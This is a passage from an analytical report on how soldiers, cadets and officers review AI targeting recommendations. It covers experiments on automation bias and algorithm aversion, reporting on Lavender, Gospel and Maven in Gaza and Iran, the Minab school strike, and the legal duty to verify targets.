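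Swaroop and colleagues found some evidence for treating hard cases differently. Among people who tended to over-rely on the AI, answering before seeing its advice raised accuracy on hard questions from 55% to 70% under time pressure. On easy questions, it mainly slowed them down. This was an exploratory analysis of part of the data, so the finding needs to be replicated.

Triage of this kind fails if the software assigns high confidence to a wrong recommendation, as it might if an enemy learned to make a bus resemble a launcher. Reviewing a random sample of the high-confidence recommendations would help the headquarters estimate how often this happens, but would catch few of the individual mistakes.

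Finally, an armed force could require its people to hold fire whenever time runs out. This is often a reasonable rule for a planned strike on a building, since the strike can usually be carried out later. It would also have prevented the loss of Flight 655. But holding fire can lead to deaths too, as the attack on USS Stark showed, and in Salatino and colleagues' dilemmas, deciding not to attack could harm allied troops.

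How sure a crew should be before firing depends on how many people would die if they were wrong either way. Suppose an approaching aircraft is either an airliner carrying 290 people or an attacker that will kill 50 sailors unless the ship shoots it down. Counting only the deaths of passengers and sailors, firing is better if 50 times the probability of an attack exceeds 290 times the probability of an airliner, so the crew must be more than about 85% sure it is an attacker. If the attack would kill 200 sailors, the threshold falls to about 59%. An incoming missile with no possible innocent explanation would justify firing at once. Nobody can work this out properly with less than a minute to decide, so a navy that wants its crews to hold fire in doubtful cases has to tell them beforehand how much doubt is enough.

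## Experiments with soldiers, officers and cadets

Most participants in the experiments on displays and deadlines were students or online volunteers. More recently, researchers in the United States, Israel and Australia have tested military personnel and cadets on tasks closer to approving a target. The American and Australian cadets usually kept to their own judgement when an AI gave wrong advice, and the Israelis approved fewer strikes when a machine had recommended them. These results are evidence against the idea that soldiers simply follow software's recommendations, but much weaker evidence that soldiers catch its mistakes.

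### Aircraft identification at West Point

The American experiment reused a task from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), a survey that asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile, with advice from an AI or a human analyst. Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to rely on it too much, and people who knew a lot to rely on it by roughly the right amount. The results broadly fitted this pattern, although the least experienced people were only slightly averse to the AI.

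Horowitz and Kahn argued that the general public was a reasonable stand-in for the military, because fairly junior personnel identify aircraft and there was no reason to think they would do it differently. Their own next experiment casts doubt on this. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. (Lauren Kahn also co-wrote the CSET study of Vincennes and Patriot, but "Kahn and colleagues" below means the West Point paper.)

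Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five aircraft and found out after each one whether they had been right. They then identified ten more, five easier and five harder, with ten or seven seconds for each and some of the features partly or completely hidden.

After most of their answers, participants saw a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The screen described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training. Participants could then keep or change their answer.

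Kahn and colleagues found that the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the analysed trials, compared with 9.0% for the civilians, a statistically significant difference. The cadets rejected right advice in 44.4% of trials and the civilians in 45.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. They think military education and training in AI may be the reason, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. They also use Vincennes as an example of algorithm aversion and repeat the claim that Aegis had identified the airliner, which the official investigation contradicts.

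### What the West Point percentages count

All four percentages are shares of all the trials in which the AI gave advice about one of the easier aircraft. The researchers decided at random whether the advice would be right, so about half of these trials had no wrong advice to follow. They also estimated the rates using only the trials with wrong advice, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. Cadets followed the wrong advice in an estimated 8.3% of these trials and civilians in 18.2%.

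The figures for rejecting right advice are harder to interpret. The paper says its analysis included only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but its totals suggest that it also included trials in which the two agreed from the start. Each of the 236 cadets identified five easier aircraft and had a four-in-nine chance of getting AI advice on each, so the expected number of trials with AI advice is about 524. The paper analysed 516, which is close to all of them.

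If so, a cadet who gave the right answer, saw the AI agree and kept the answer would be counted as rejecting correct advice. The AI's advice would have been correct in about 258 of the 516 trials, and the paper counts 229 of these as algorithm aversion. The cadets had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly. At that rate, they would already have agreed with the AI in about 199 of the 258 trials, leaving only about 30 of the 229 cases in which they rejected a correction. Algorithm aversion would then have occurred in about 6% of all trials rather than 44%. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because the test aircraft were harder to identify than the practice ones.

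The same problem affects the wrong-advice trials. If someone had already made the AI's mistake, keeping that answer would count as a correct rejection. If the cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, they switched to the AI's wrong answer in about 11% of the wrong-advice trials where their first answer was right.

For the civilians, the equivalent figure could be as high as 35%, because they had identified only 52% of the practice aircraft correctly, when guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%. Someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice from a source that was supposedly tested extensively, so much of what the paper calls automation bias among the civilians may have been a sensible response to not knowing the answer.

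The gap between cadets and civilians remained after the adjustment for practice scores, but scores on five aircraft are only a rough measure of skill. The groups also differed in other ways. The civilians came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, before AI tools became so common. The cadets were more likely to be men and to be studying science or engineering. Knowing more about AI did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice, which is some evidence against the idea that AI training protected the cadets. However, this test was designed to detect a steady rise or fall, so it could have missed a curve like the one in the earlier survey.

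Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the screen described the adviser as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of justified confidence. The cadets responded reasonably to what they had read, but the description was misleading because both kinds of adviser were right about half the time. Relying on claims about testing may protect cadets well if the claims are honest, but not if a supplier exaggerates.

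The cadets responded almost identically to advice from an AI and advice from a human analyst, so by this measure they showed no algorithm aversion. This comparison is better evidence about algorithm aversion than the 44.4% figure because it tests whether people reject advice on account of its source.

The experiment shows that young people in military training seldom change an answer they have already given when an AI wrongly contradicts it, at least on a task they can do fairly well. Kahn and colleagues point out that the experiment could not measure errors of omission.

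### Israeli personnel and a replica of a targeting aid

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), which the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published online in July, is the largest military study. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI decision aid used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, participants would assess intelligence about a target that came from either an AI or human analysts.

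Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from AI. The gap was largest when the strike was likely to cause a lot of harm to civilians. Giving participants more detailed information eliminated it. Shereshevsky found no evidence of automation bias, but notes that this is a single study with clear limitations.

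The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), calls the result strong evidence of algorithm aversion. Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's summary reports the size of the gap or whether any of the machine's recommendations were wrong.

People can approve fewer of a machine's targets and still be bad at catching its mistakes, so it matters a great deal whether the experiments included wrong recommendations. In the invented example below, officers review the same 100 recommended targets in both columns, of which 80 are sound and 20 are not. Only the stated source of the recommendations differs.

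| | Source given as human analysts | Source given as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sound targets approved | 76 of 80 | 68 of 80 |
| Unsound targets approved | 17 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| All targets approved | 93 of 100 | 84 of 100 |

The officers are more suspicious of the AI but not much better at telling when it is wrong. A researcher who compared only the totals would find algorithm aversion, but the officers still approve 80% of the AI's unsound targets. They also reject 12 sound ones, so they make 28 errors, whereas approving everything would have produced 20.

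A comparison between sources can show whether people defer more to a machine than to a colleague, but not whether they defer too much to both. The captain's adviser on Vincennes said he reacted to people he considered reliable, and those people were wrong about the aircraft. If officers tend to approve whatever an intelligence section sends them, such an experiment could find that they trust the machine less, even though there is still a serious problem with their review.

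The effect of detailed information is ambiguous for the same reason. The extra detail may have helped participants recognise sound recommendations, or it may have made every recommendation more persuasive. According to the abstract, the explanatory features promoted "more thoughtful evaluations", but only a test that included wrong recommendations could show whether more thought led people to reject them. In online experiments by Bansal and colleagues, explanations often increased acceptance of both right and wrong advice.

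When many civilians might die, an officer may be reluctant to accept a machine's recommendation, even without doubting its accuracy, because they think a person who can answer for the assessment should have made it. This is a defensible moral view. But if the software were better than human analysts at estimating how many people were in a building, officers who gave more weight to the analysts could kill more civilians.

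The study's strengths are that it was large, used real military personnel and closely copied a working system. It is evidence against the claim that people approve a recommendation simply because it comes from a machine that seems objective.

Such a machine would not necessarily lead to fewer strikes. Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that finds 50 in a day. Even if reviewers approved only half of the system's targets, they would approve more than 9,000 a year.

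### Australian cadets and labels on a video

The Israeli participants judged intelligence that someone or something else had gathered. Researchers in Australia tested whether labels would influence people who could see the possible target themselves. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports two rounds of experiments in 2024 with 81 cadets from the Australian Defence Force Academy.

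Each cadet played a gunner protecting colleagues with a remotely controlled weapon and watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each. In one set of clips, a person came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera. In another, a person walked past with a gun or a phone. The cadets had orders to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent, and the researchers counted shooting as correct if the person had a weapon. Some clips had correct labels, some had wrong ones and some had none. The labels imitated those of a commercial system that draws boxes around objects and names them.

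The labels made no significant difference to the 54 cadets in the first round. The researchers thought the picture might have been too clear for anyone to need help, so they darkened and blurred the clips and tested another 27 cadets. The labels still made no significant difference. The table shows how often the cadets made the right decision.

| | Clear clips | Blurred clips |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 78.6% | 69.4% |
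| No labels | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| Wrong labels | 75.9% | 72.2% |

The paper attributes these figures to the cabin clips alone, but they match its totals for both sets. In the blurred clips, cadets did best with wrong labels, almost certainly by chance. Each of those percentages is based on about 108 decisions, so the gap between correct and wrong labels is only three decisions.

The small numbers also limit what can be concluded from the lack of a difference. The margin of error on the gap between correct and wrong labels is roughly plus or minus eight percentage points for the clear clips and 12 for the blurred ones. The experiment could easily have missed a label's effect if it made people shoot the wrong person one extra time in 20, which would be a serious danger.

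*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, a shorter account of the experiments by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, suggests two main explanations. The researchers had told the cadets beforehand that the labels could be wrong, which may have led the cadets to ignore them. People also tend to trust what they see for themselves over information from an unfamiliar system.

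Neither explanation implies that the cadets were right to ignore the labels. They often mistook the camera, which had an unusual shape, for a weapon. In the researchers' model, cadets who saw a clear clip of a person in military clothing with wrong labels had a 94% chance of deciding correctly if the person held a rifle, but only 32% if the person held the camera. Good labels could have corrected many mistakes, but they made no significant difference in these clips either. The cadets were also very confident in their decisions, even the wrong ones.

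The main report says the cadets hesitated to shoot. It states that in the clear clips they were right 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9% of the time when they should have fired. This conflicts with the report's own model, in which cadets were much more likely to make a mistake when the person held a camera than when the person held a rifle. The numbers make more sense if 96.1% of decisions to hold fire were right and 68.9% of decisions to shoot were right. In that case, nearly a third of the shots in the clear clips, and more than a third in the blurred ones, were at unarmed people.

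The cadets' independence from the machine was therefore a weak safeguard, because correct labels did little to help them when they had misjudged what they saw.

Many cadets said they stopped trusting the AI after its first mistake. Their distrust was reasonable, because as many clips had wrong labels as correct ones, but Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues present it as a sign of how fragile trust in AI is. They recommend setting the AI's reliability at 80% in future experiments.

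The experiments show that labels do not automatically override people's own perception, at least when people can see the object, expect errors and have no long experience of the software being right. This finding may not apply to a reviewer of satellite images who has relied on the same software for a year.

### Why the results seem to contradict the laboratory record

Differences in what the experiments compared explain some of the disagreement. The table sets the three military studies beside Skitka's flight simulation because the simulation is the clearest laboratory example of automation bias.

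| Experiment | Main comparison | How often the advice was wrong | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka's flight simulation | People with and without an aid | About 6% of instructions | Missed events and wrong instructions followed |
| Kahn and colleagues | Cadets and civilians | About half | Whether people changed their first answer |
| *Black Box Warfare* | AI and human analysts as the source | Not stated in the abstract | Approval of strikes |
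| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | Correct, wrong and no labels | Half of the labelled clips | Whether people were right to shoot or hold fire |

In the Israeli experiment, people gave fewer approvals when the advice came from a machine than from a human analyst. This does not contradict Skitka's finding that students missed events the aid did not announce. A person can prefer a colleague's advice to a machine's and still stop checking the gauges once a machine monitors them.

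The studies also differ in whether people examined the evidence before they saw advice. Skitka's students could follow an instruction without checking anything, whereas the West Point cadets had to study the aircraft and commit to a judgment first. In other experiments, that step made people rely less on poor advice. The low rate at which the cadets followed wrong advice therefore reflects the procedure as much as the cadets, and a force that shows its reviewers the software's label first should not expect the same rate.

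Reviewers may also have come to trust software they use every day, as participants could with Skitka's mostly accurate aid. The advice in the West Point and Australian experiments was right about half the time, so it gave no useful information about which of the two possible answers was correct. The review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found more automation bias when an aid was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The software that armed forces buy will presumably be right much more than half the time, and so may be harder to doubt.

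People do sometimes follow useless advice, however. In the two experiments in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, participants identified threats and then received random feedback from a robot. They reversed enough right answers to reduce their accuracy by about 20%. Those whose first answer was wrong were less confident and more willing to reverse it. Confidence may explain some of the difference from the Australian experiments, where cadets felt sure of what they had seen and mostly ignored the labels. If so, advice influences people most when they find the evidence hard to read.

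None of the military participants had much to do besides the main task, whereas Skitka's students also had a joystick task. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and the Australian session took about 20. Some Australian cadets complained that the clips were slow and lacked urgency. Automation bias is also less likely among people with a single task when advice is simple to check, as it was in the American and Australian experiments. The West Point cadets compared three features with a guide, and the Australians looked at what a person was holding.

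Short sessions also leave out fatigue. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a 2025 study of a simulated undersea task, tested people at times of high and low alertness. Automatic cues did not help them detect and classify threats when they were alert. When tired, they detected threats no worse with the cues but were more confident in their false alarms. A tired reviewer on a night shift might therefore be as accurate as in the daytime but less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

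Finally, nobody in these experiments could kill anyone or get into trouble for a bad decision. The West Point cadets earned a small course credit for finishing the survey, whatever their answers. Real consequences might make reviewers more careful, but they might also make a machine's recommendation more welcome, because reviewers could put some of the blame on it. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues propose testing this by telling participants more about what is at stake. The Belgian cadets and officers studied by Salatino and colleagues felt slightly less responsible when they had an AI recommendation.

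Refusing a strike in a survey also has no consequences for the person refusing. Israeli personnel who were wary of the machine in an experiment might behave differently in a headquarters that expected them to approve targets, and the experiment cannot show how.

Two results suggest that people resist a machine's advice more when it favours attacking than when it favours holding fire. Participants in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* were less willing to change "civilian ally" to "enemy" than the reverse, and the Israeli personnel were most reluctant to follow the machine when many civilians might be hurt. This tendency would help to protect civilians from a planned strike, but on a ship under attack it could make the crew too ready to believe software that has mistaken an incoming attacker for an airliner.

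## Reports from AI targeting systems in use

The experiments with soldiers and cadets put no lives at risk, but people have approved real strikes in Gaza and Iran with the help of AI decision aids. Some insiders describe approvals that were very quick or involved little checking. Almost all of this evidence comes from unnamed officers and officials or from spokesmen. It can show that poor review happened, but not how common it was.

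### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

The Israeli military used an AI decision aid called Gospel to find tunnels, rockets and other military sites in Gaza, and another called Lavender to pick out people. Lavender gives each person a score for how likely they are to belong to a militant group. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant raises the score, and so does changing phone numbers and addresses often. These details come from a Washington Post investigation, republished by the NZ Herald, based on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the systems.

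The best-known claim about review in Gaza, that it took about 20 seconds, comes from +972 Magazine, the Israeli-Palestinian news site that first reported Lavender's existence. The Post's sources described more varied practices.

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| An officer gave each target about 20 seconds | The officer, unnamed, to +972 Magazine |
| Vetting a recommendation took from three minutes to five hours | The Post, without attributing the figures to anyone |
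| At the start of the war, the military cut the human intelligence needed to confirm a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one | Two unnamed people, to the Post |
| Some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without corroborating Lavender's prediction at all | One unnamed soldier, to the Post |
| At times, the only check was that the target was male | One unnamed person, to the Post |
| An officer must approve every recommendation | An unnamed intelligence official, to the Post |

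These claims could all be true. Units may have worked differently, and a 20-second approval could have been the whole check or the last step after hours of work by other people. The rule requires an officer to approve each recommendation but sets no minimum review time.

The military told the Post it was "off the mark" to claim that its use of AI endangers lives. It said the tools had, if anything, reduced harm to civilians and made a human-led process more accurate. The Post quotes no figures to support this, and reports that an internal audit found one language-processing tool less accurate than a human officer.

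Staff numbers do not show how rushed the reviewers were. The military announced on 2 November 2023 that Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets, or about 460 a day since the war began. About 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the centre that produced targets. If each worked eight hours a day, they had about five hours of labour for every target bombed. But they also had other work, and nobody has published how many recommendations they considered. If they considered ten for every target bombed, the average would be about half an hour per recommendation.

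The Post's reporting can also be read as evidence about the standards commanders chose, rather than about reviewers who trusted a machine too much. Someone has to decide how high a man's Lavender score must be before he counts as a target. Suppose that 100 men each have a score of 80% and that the scores are accurate, so 20 of the men are not militants. A reviewer who has no other information and approves all 100 is applying the commander's threshold correctly, and more scepticism would not help the reviewer find the 20.

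Other thresholds were matters of policy. A former legal adviser to the military told the Post that in 2014 the military accepted one civilian death for a high-level militant. The Israeli organisation Breaking the Silence, citing soldiers' testimony, puts the number in the recent war at about 15 for a low-level militant. One soldier described software that estimated how many people remained in an area from the phones connected to a nearby mast, and marked a building green if it was at most 25% occupied. The estimate did not count people whose phones were switched off or children without phones. A commander who trusted the green marking would be relying on a bad measurement, and examining the marking more carefully would not have revealed the people it missed.

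Lavender's accuracy is uncertain. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* gives it a "10% false positive rate", which could mean that 10% of the men on Lavender's list were not militants, or that Lavender listed 10% of the men who were not militants. Under the second reading, in a population with 30,000 militants and 470,000 other men, the list would include 47,000 non-militants.

According to the Post's sources, senior commanders did not know whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human intelligence, which is perhaps the most important detail for human oversight. An analyst could click through to the underlying information, but the reports sent up the chain of command did not distinguish between the two sources. *Black Box Warfare* reports that Israeli personnel were more reluctant to approve strikes when they knew that the intelligence came from an AI, and officers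 cannot apply such caution if they are not told the source.

### Maven in the war with Iran

US Central Command used the Maven Smart System in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. After three weeks, the US campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to figures from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026).

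Staff had chosen targets for the opening day before the war began, and several people can review targets at once, so each target may have received more review than the minute and a half or less that dividing 24 hours by 1,000 targets suggests. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that reviewers had an "exceedingly small" window, but he is an outside observer and the article gives no times.

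General Michael Kurilla, who led Central Command before Admiral Cooper, said in April that the command had built a system able to attack more than 1,000 targets every 24 hours. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, a CNN report from May, Lyngaas quotes him as adding that Cooper was using the same system against Iran. Kurilla, who helped build the system, was describing what it can do, not how well people checked its output.

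The claim that 20 people with Maven can do the work of 2,000 predates the war. Republic World says it comes from earlier exercises, but some reports on the war don't distinguish those exercises from the war itself. The Bulgarian site Money.bg, for example, includes the claim in an account of how the military chose targets in Iran. No published figure shows how many people reviewed targets during the war.

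Reports also differ on what Claude, the Anthropic language model used in Maven, did. Newsmax reports that it let people ask Maven questions in ordinary language. Lyngaas, citing several sources, reports that it sifted data to flag potential targets, and Republic World reports that it ranked targets by importance. These jobs carry different risks. An analyst who gets a wrong answer to a question may be able to check it against the data, but one who works from the top of a ranked list may never reach a target that the model ranked too low. The Pentagon and Palantir, which makes Maven, declined to comment on the system's performance in the war.

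Officials have consistently said that people make the final decision. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal decisions. Nothing in the public reporting contradicts him. But his statement is about who has authority, and it would be true whether an officer studied a target for an hour or approved it at a glance.

### The school in Minab

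On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Within a week, US military investigators thought American forces were probably responsible, Stewart and Ali reported in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*. The Pentagon then opened a formal investigation under a general from outside Central Command, Fox News reported in *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*.

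By 26 November it had not released the findings. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* attributed the plan to unnamed sources, while a Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing. The main official finding now public comes from a United Nations fact-finding mission. It concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime, and that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target.

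Counts of the dead differ. In the first days, Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said that 150 students had died, which Reuters could not confirm. Fox News reported Iranian claims of 168 to 180 total deaths. Lyngaas cites Iranian state media reports that at least 168 children died, so someone may have mistaken the total for the number of children. The UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). O'Connor gives 156 civilians, including 120 children.

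A breakdown by US congressman Thomas Massie, relayed by the Iranian agency Mehr News, also totals 156, but only if a teacher's unborn child is counted. Bloomberg's investigation reported more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children.

That investigation, *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), is the fullest account of what went wrong. It relies on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry, who said that two American Tomahawk missiles hit the school, which stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. US records still listed the site as military. Satellite images show that new walls and entrances separated the school from the base by about 2017, and that in 2018 it had brightly painted walls and play markings. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting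 database.

The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* relays a New York Times finding that targeting officials relied on imagery about seven years old that did not show the school. That is hard to reconcile with the dates, since imagery that old would be from about 2019, after the walls and markings had appeared. The officials may have used an older or less detailed image, or failed to recognise the school.

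Staff entered the site into Maven with its old classification, and Maven recommended it as one of the targets for the first day. The officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command personnel relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Why they expected this is unclear. Palantir said that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

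In these accounts, Maven seems to have passed on a mistake already in the database, as a paper list would have done. Nobody has reported that it misclassified an image of the school or produced the military label itself. The officials describe a human error of omission, in which people left out a check because they thought the software was doing it.

The error differs from the omissions in Skitka's flight simulation, where the students' aid was supposed to announce every event but sometimes failed to. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Palantir added a function for catching stale intelligence to Maven after the strike, so Maven may not have had one before. If so, people relied on a safeguard that did not exist. The identification supervisor aboard Vincennes made a similar mistake when he assumed that his transponder device followed the aircraft he had selected. In both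 cases people needed to know what the system did not do, and telling them how often it was wrong would not have prevented the mistake.

Minab also differs from the loss of Flight 655 in that a reviewer could have identified the target by looking at satellite images. The airliner remained ambiguous until the missiles hit it, but the school operated openly and had appeared in commercial satellite images for years. The building was also not approaching anyone, so there was less pressure to decide quickly. A reviewer with a recent image and an hour to check it would have had a good chance of catching the mistake.

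The officials gave other reasons why nobody did. The administration demanded an overwhelming first day, which left less time to settle on targets. Maven also cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes, though that figure doesn't cover the time reviewers spent on each target. Hegseth had cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports officials saying that the wider programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the previous year, but Bloomberg says it is unclear whether it would have spared this school.

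The haste and the staff cuts could have led to the same strike without any AI. But without Maven, the staff might have had to look at each site for longer, and somebody might have noticed the playground. The unpublished report may settle this, but only if investigators could reconstruct what each person saw and did.

Central Command has responded by tightening its procedures and expanding its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Several targeting experts cited in The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets* hope that automatic comparison with public sources such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for people to examine.

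This is sensible, because software can compare every site with a public map, which a tired analyst will not do. Palantir's new function has reportedly caught some anomalies, though nobody has published how many it missed. Reviewers may now do less checking for stale records themselves, but the net effect could still be good.

### What logs would settle

Journalists can establish that something happened at least once, such as a strike on a man nobody had checked, but they can't easily establish how often, because their sources are not a random sample. An officer troubled by what he did has more reason to call a reporter than one who spent the week rejecting bad recommendations. Spokesmen have the opposite incentive and describe the rules rather than how people follow them.

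Counting requires a log that records, for each recommendation, what the screen displayed, what evidence the reviewer opened, how long the reviewer spent, and whether the reviewer approved, refused or asked for more information. An armed force could then find out whether 20-second approvals were typical and whether reviewers stopped refusing when the queue was long. In the Minab case, a log could show whether anyone opened an image of the site and whether its date was visible.

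A log of approvals and refusals does not show which were right. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that whether a person or a machine decides matters less than "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing practice can produce these errors faster.

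Outsiders have no list of the strikes that involved AI. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, the number of US strikes in Iraq and Syria aided by Maven's algorithms is still classified. Shabibi found no evidence that introducing AI reduced civilian harm in Somalia. If civilian deaths rise after an armed force adopts a new system, the cause could be the system, looser rules or a faster campaign. Separating these causes would require comparing strikes that used the system with similar strikes that did not.

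### Options that the software never shows

Even complete records of approvals would leave out options that never reached the reviewer. Eli Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, argues in *The Triage Trap* (2026) that AI decision aids can narrow a commander's options before the commander knows there is a choice. Talbert distinguishes this from automation bias, in which the commander can still see the other targets. In the triage trap, the software displays one target, and the commander can only accept or refuse it.

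Suppose that a headquarters wants to stop a rocket crew. It could bomb the house where the crew is sleeping, which would be expected to kill six civilians. It could instead wait until the crew drives into open country, where a strike would be expected to kill none, but there is a one-in-five chance of losing track of the crew. The software ranks options by their probability of success and displays only the strike on the house. The reviewer confirms that the crew is there, judges the strike lawful and approves it. The log shows a correct recommendation and a careful approval, but nobody was asked whether to wait, which another commander might have chosen to do.

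St. John's experiment with naval officers gives this argument some support. Shortening the list of responses changed the officers' orders but not how threatening they thought the aircraft was. Talbert's own evidence is weaker, and Talbert presents it as an illustration rather than proof. In a training exercise, software watching hotel cameras gave low priority to the feed that showed a disguised man leaving by a side door, and an analyst found him only by rewinding the footage.

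One reply is that people have always filtered commanders' options. A commander in 1991 also saw only what the staff had prepared, and a tired staff may leave out more than software does. Software can also show people something they would have missed, though this is not always a benefit. During the 2019 raid on the leader of Islamic State, according to Shabibi, Maven detected a vehicle that people had overlooked, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died, and a survivor says they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim.

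Another reply is that showing reviewers everything would make matters worse. The naval officers in the TADMUS simulator had all the data and lost track of it. It is more useful to ask which alternatives a reviewer should always see. For deliberate strikes, where there is time, Talbert wants doctrine to require systems to present competing explanations, other targets or explicit uncertainty. Talbert would not require this in missile defence. In the example, it would be enough to require that every proposed strike on a house appear beside the option of waiting.

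Talbert also proposes safeguards at the moment of approval. One person would find a target and another would authorise it, giving a one-sentence reason. The screen would hide the machine's confidence figure until the analyst had recorded a judgement. The last safeguard is weaker than the arrangement that helped people in the experiments, because the analyst would still see the recommendation before making that judgement. He accepts that no safeguard at this stage can fully restore an option that the software has already removed.

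### More targets, all of them lawful

The argument about volume starts by assuming that every target is lawful, the software is accurate and the reviewers make no mistakes. The law of war requires an armed force to weigh each attack's expected harm to civilians against its military advantage. If lawful strikes kill an average of one civilian for every two strikes, 50 strikes kill 25 civilians and 5,000 kill 2,500, with no reviewer error in either case.

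This matters only if a shortage of targets was limiting the number of strikes, as it apparently was in Gaza. Israel's former chief of staff, Aviv Kohavi, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the AI system produced 100 a day, about 730 times the earlier rate. Two people familiar with the operation told the Post that when the list of targets ran low after October 2023, Gospel refilled it and the bombing continued without pause.

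Supporters reply that the faster Israel finds and removes enemy capabilities, the shorter the war and the fewer the casualties, as Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America told the Post. This could be right. Total civilian deaths equal the number of strikes a day times the deaths per strike times the length of the war in days. If AI triples the number of daily strikes and deaths per strike stay the same, the total falls only if the war lasts less than a third as long. If better intelligence also halves the deaths per strike, the total falls if the war lasts less than two-thirds as long.

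Neither war gives much support to the hope of a quick end. The war in Gaza had lasted 14 months when the Post published its investigation, and the fighting with Iran was still going on nine months after the first strikes. Admiral Cooper reportedly told Washington in July that the list of Iranian targets was mostly exhausted. But nobody knows how long either war would have lasted with slower targeting, and a slower campaign might have given Iran more time to fire missiles.

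Political leaders and commanders, not software, decide how much to bomb, and they could use a longer list to choose the targets that matter most. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, describes a British practice that allows for this choice. A legal adviser considers whether a strike could be lawful, and a policy adviser considers whether it should happen at all, since a lawful strike can still alienate an ally or a local population. However, an adviser who takes targets one at a time may find each worth striking and never consider whether the thousandth is worth striking after the other 999. Somebody has to review the total, for example by setting a weekly limit on expected civilian deaths and requiring a new decision to exceed it.

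## Rules for human control compared with the evidence

The law of war, US policy and British policy all make people responsible for attacks but are vague about what a person must do before approving a machine's recommendation. None of the public rules described here sets a minimum time for review or a limit on how many wrong recommendations reviewers may let through.

### The duty to verify a target

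Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, comes closest to a legal standard for reviewing targets. People who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. They must also choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian losses, and call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

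The duty is the same whether an analyst or a program suggested the target. An officer who approves a recommendation that nobody has checked relies entirely on the software to verify the target. That might be defensible with very accurate software, but the article doesn't specify how accurate it would have to be.

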